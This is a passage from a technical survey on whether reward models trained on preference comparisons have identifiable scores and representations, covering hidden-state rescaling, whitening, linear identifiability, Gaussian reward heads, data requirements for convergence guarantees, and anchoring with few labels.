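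Unlike the rescaling of ReLU units, this works for any backbone flexible enough to compute Vh. It also undermines the idea that scores are reliable near an anchor, because it can change which responses are near. Suppose responses A, B and C have hidden states (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 2), with W = (1, 1). B is 3 units from A, and C is 2. If we multiply the second entry of each hidden state by 10 and divide its weight by 10, the scores stay at 0, 3 and 2, but C is now 20 units from A, while B is still 3. A developer who trusted only scores within 5 units of the anchor A would trust the scores of both B and C in the first network, but only B's in the second.

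The loss doesn't determine V, so the training procedure does. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove this in *From Plato to Aristotle* for a linear autoencoder, a small model that compresses its input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another. The second half of the model undoes V, but the choice of V determines whether separate training runs agree on the distances between inputs. Preregistered tests on the small models confirmed the main predictions, but results on trained networks that didn't meet the theorem's conditions contradicted several of them. Nobody can yet determine V from the training recipe of a large model.

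Another option is to impose a rule on the hidden states. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning*, study models that encode two inputs separately and multiply the encodings to get a score, as the image–text model CLIP does. If each encoding has d entries, an invertible matrix has d² free numbers, or 262,144 for d = 512. Common rules remove different amounts of this freedom.

| Rule | Changes that remain possible |
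|---|---|
| None | any invertible matrix |
| Give every encoding length 1 | rotations |
| Allow no negative entries | reordering and rescaling the entries, under extra conditions on the data |
| Whitening | reordering the entries and reversing their signs |

Whitening makes the entries of each encoding uncorrelated. In the version that Zhao and Li analyze, it also gives every entry of one encoding an average square of 1 and puts the entries of the other in order of decreasing average square. Their proof requires each pattern linking the two inputs to have a different strength. Halving the gap between two squared strengths quadruples the data needed to separate the patterns to the same accuracy. In their experiments, independently trained CLIP models differed by a single rotation, and removing it by whitening exposed axes that people could interpret.

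This result doesn't carry over to a reward model. A single-output head has one pattern with nonzero strength, and all the others tie at zero, so the proof's condition fails as soon as h has two entries. After whitening, the hidden states can still be rotated arbitrarily. Even where whitening works perfectly, it doesn't change any score, so it adds no constraint on b(x).

### Representations determined up to a linear map

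Some theorems seem to give stronger guarantees. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews one that applies to language models, which give each possible next word y a probability proportional to e^(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the hidden state for the text x and g(y) is a vector for the word. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every text, then f(x) = A·f′(x) for a single invertible matrix A, so their hidden states can differ only by a linear transformation.

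This helps anyone who trains probes, because a quantity that a linear probe can read in one of the models is also linear in the other. The favorable case at the start of this section therefore holds in both models or in neither. The matrix A can still stretch, rotate and reverse directions, so Sadeghi and Becker had to convert probes and steering vectors between models.

The theorem needs diversity, meaning that the vectors f and g must spread over all the dimensions of the hidden state. That takes more possible outputs than dimensions. Language models easily have enough. GPT-2, for example, chooses among about 50,000 tokens, and its hidden states have on the order of a thousand entries. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) calls the condition extremely mild for this reason. A reward head has only one output, so it can't meet this condition. With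 the head (1, 0), the first entry of h has to be the score, but the second can be any function of the input. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves a similar result for classifiers with enough capacity, and it too covers only the part of the representation that matters for the classification. The guarantee therefore comes from pretraining the backbone, and fine-tuning on preferences alone does nothing to preserve it.

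The other assumption is that the two models have exactly equal output distributions, but those of real models are only close. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have nearly identical output distributions, as measured by KL divergence, while no linear map relates their hidden states. This can happen because unlikely outputs add very little to KL divergence. If one model gives a word a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the difference adds about 0.000007 to the divergence. But the log probabilities differ by 6.9, and f(x)·g(y) is the log probability up to a constant for each text. In practice, some classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, performed about equally well but had very different representations.

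Nielsen and colleagues recover a guarantee by measuring closeness in log-probabilities instead. Two models that are close on this measure must have nearly linearly related hidden states, and in their synthetic experiments, wider networks were closer to each other. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) takes the same approach and also covers models with more labels than dimensions. Larger language models may therefore come closer to the ideal case, but the evidence comes from small experiments.

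### Two heads on one backbone

The Gaussian reward model adds another complication, because its mean and its standard deviation come from the same hidden state. In the version that Fang and colleagues train, with hidden state ψ, two linear heads compute

r = w_r·ψ and s² = log(1 + e^(w_v·ψ)),

where the second formula, called softplus, keeps s² positive. Comparisons constrain only the ratio of the gap in r to the combined s, so training can correct a wrong prediction by changing either one.

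A free c(x) alone could produce the strong correlation between r and s that Fang and colleagues found without anchors. If three prompts each have a response with r = 1 and s = 1, and c(x) is 1, 2 and 4 for those prompts, the pairs (r, s) become (1, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 4). They are perfectly correlated, but only because of c(x), so the correlation is not evidence about whether good responses are controversial. Nobody has shown that this explains the correlation in the real models, where good responses might actually divide people more.

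With a frozen backbone, the softplus formula would remove some of the ambiguity. Doubling every s multiplies every s² by 4. For large inputs, softplus is nearly linear, so larger weights can produce this change. For very negative inputs, it is nearly exponential, so the head has to add a constant to the input instead. No single change to w_v does both, so the shape of softplus fixes a unit. That unit is a convention that comes from the choice of formula, not from the annotators. Once the backbone trains too, it can reshape ψ to avoid this constraint.

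### How much data the guarantees need

Fang and colleagues prove that, with two anchor thresholds, the errors in r and in the logarithm of s shrink to zero as data accumulate. With n the number of comparisons or anchor labels, whichever is smaller, the error shrinks as

n^(−α/(2α + d)),

where d is the number of entries in the hidden state and α measures how smooth the true functions are. (A function with α = 2 has, roughly, a slope that changes gradually.) The rate comes from a balance between two kinds of error. Approximating a smooth function of d variables with K simple pieces leaves an error of about K^(−α/d), and estimating K pieces from n labels adds an error of about √(K/n).

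If α = 2 and d = 10, halving the approximation error requires the number of pieces K to grow by a factor of 2^(10/2) = 32. Halving the estimation error as well then takes 32 × 4 = 128 times as much data.

| Entries in the hidden state | Data needed to halve the error, α = 2 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 16 times as much |
| 10 | 128 times as much |
| 100 | about 10¹⁶ times as much |
| 1,000 | about 10¹⁵¹ times as much |

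Real hidden states have thousands of entries, and at that size the theorem gives essentially no guarantee about the next batch of labels. It covers the worst-case reward function. The true one might depend on only a few combinations of entries, in which case learning could be far faster, and this is probably why reward models work at all. But any guarantee then depends on human preferences being simple, which the theorem doesn't establish.

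The proof also assumes a fixed hidden state, whereas Fang and colleagues train the backbone along with the heads in their experiments. It further requires every region of the space of hidden states to contain a reasonable share of the data. Splitting each of 1,000 entries into a low half and a high half gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ regions, far more than any dataset could cover.

The theorem bounds the average error over the training distribution, too. If one response in 1,000 is about tax law and the model misjudges each of those by 10 points, they add only about 0.3 to the root-mean-square error. Kinds of prompts that never occur in training, such as the long prompts in the two-network example, add nothing to it, however badly the model misjudges them.

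The proof's guarantee also comes entirely from the anchors. The proof uses only the fact that wrong values of r and s can't improve the comparison loss on average, so the comparisons add noise to the bound but no information. With a million comparisons and 1,000 anchor labels, the guarantee is the one for about 1,000 data points. The constants are also unfavorable. When r and the logarithm of s are between −1 and 1 and the thresholds are at −1 and 1, the proof guarantees only that a squared error of 1 raises the anchor loss by roughly 10⁻¹⁷. A sharper proof could surely do better, but this theorem shows that the method is consistent and doesn't show how much data a developer needs.

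### Convergence for neural Bradley–Terry models

Sun and colleagues prove a comparable result for plain Bradley–Terry training, in which a neural network maps a fixed embedding of the prompt and response to a score. With enough comparisons, the gaps between learned scores approach the true gaps. If the true reward has a smoothness of 2 and choice rates near 0% or 100% are rare enough, the error in the gaps shrinks as n^(−2/(4 + d)), apart from logarithmic factors, which is the same rate as in the table above. The result also requires training to end close to the lowest achievable loss, in a network whose weights are bounded and mostly zero.

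Their summary is that the model converges to the real reward "up to an additive constant". This constant is the same for all prompts only if some comparisons cross prompts, as their setup allows. Otherwise the theorem constrains only the reward differences between responses to the same prompt, and the offset b(x) can vary freely from prompt to prompt.

The error in a gap also includes a factor of 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the choice rate. This factor is 4 when annotators split evenly and about 100 when they choose one response 99% of the time. Sun and colleagues conclude that annotators should compare responses that are fairly close in value.

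Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) seem to recommend the opposite in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*. They bound regret, the value lost by choosing the response that the learned reward ranks highest, and their bound is sharper when people clearly prefer the best response. Both results can hold because identifying the best response is a different task from measuring how far its reward exceeds the others. With 100 comparisons and a 99% choice rate, the better response is clear, but the estimated reward gap of 4.6 has a standard error of about 1. With a 55% choice rate, the gap and its standard error are both about 0.2, so the better response is uncertain. Regret within a prompt doesn't depend on b(x), so the bound is a guarantee for uses that don't need the reward's zero point.

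### Frozen features and small heads

A developer can avoid some of these problems by freezing a pretrained backbone and training only a small head on its hidden states. This fixes V and prevents scale from moving between the backbone and the head. With a linear head, the problem is again the one at the start of this section, with d + 1 unknowns. There may be thousands, so either the anchors have to be numerous and varied or the fit needs a penalty to select one of the solutions that match them. This still assumes that the quantity of interest is linear in the frozen features, including on prompts unlike the labelled ones. The fitted head is also valid only for that backbone. Shire and Kim found that replacing a backbone with a newer version can move a probe's scores past a fixed threshold.

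A small nonlinear head still leaves a free function, but it can work well in practice. Sun and colleagues trained such heads, along with decision trees, on frozen embeddings from six language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons labelled by an existing reward model. Responses selected using the heads were better than the language models' default responses, and this took far less data than the worst-case rates would suggest.

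Comparisons across prompts did better still, especially when the two responses to each prompt were close in quality. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the larger gaps between responses to different prompts, which make annotators' choices more reliable. In one of their calculations, quadrupling the variance of the responses' values raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 78%. The test doesn't show whether cross-prompt comparisons determine b(x), because it only involves picking the best of 500 responses to each prompt.

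### Good results with few anchors

The strongest practical reply is that partial anchoring seems to work. Fang and colleagues tested it on real data with half of the anchor labels. In their simulation, they varied the share of labels from 10% to 100%, and the anchored model kept improving as the share grew.

In the simulation, the training and test responses came from the same distribution, so every test response had anchored neighbors. Both results require the missing labels to be spread evenly, so that the remaining ones still cover every kind of prompt.

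Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's training experiment is better evidence that a network can apply a learned shift to new prompts, because none of the 1,123 test prompts was among the 5,239 training prompts, although all of them came from the same dataset. Neither group withheld the labels for an entire kind of prompt, whereas the anchors in the two-network example included no long prompts.
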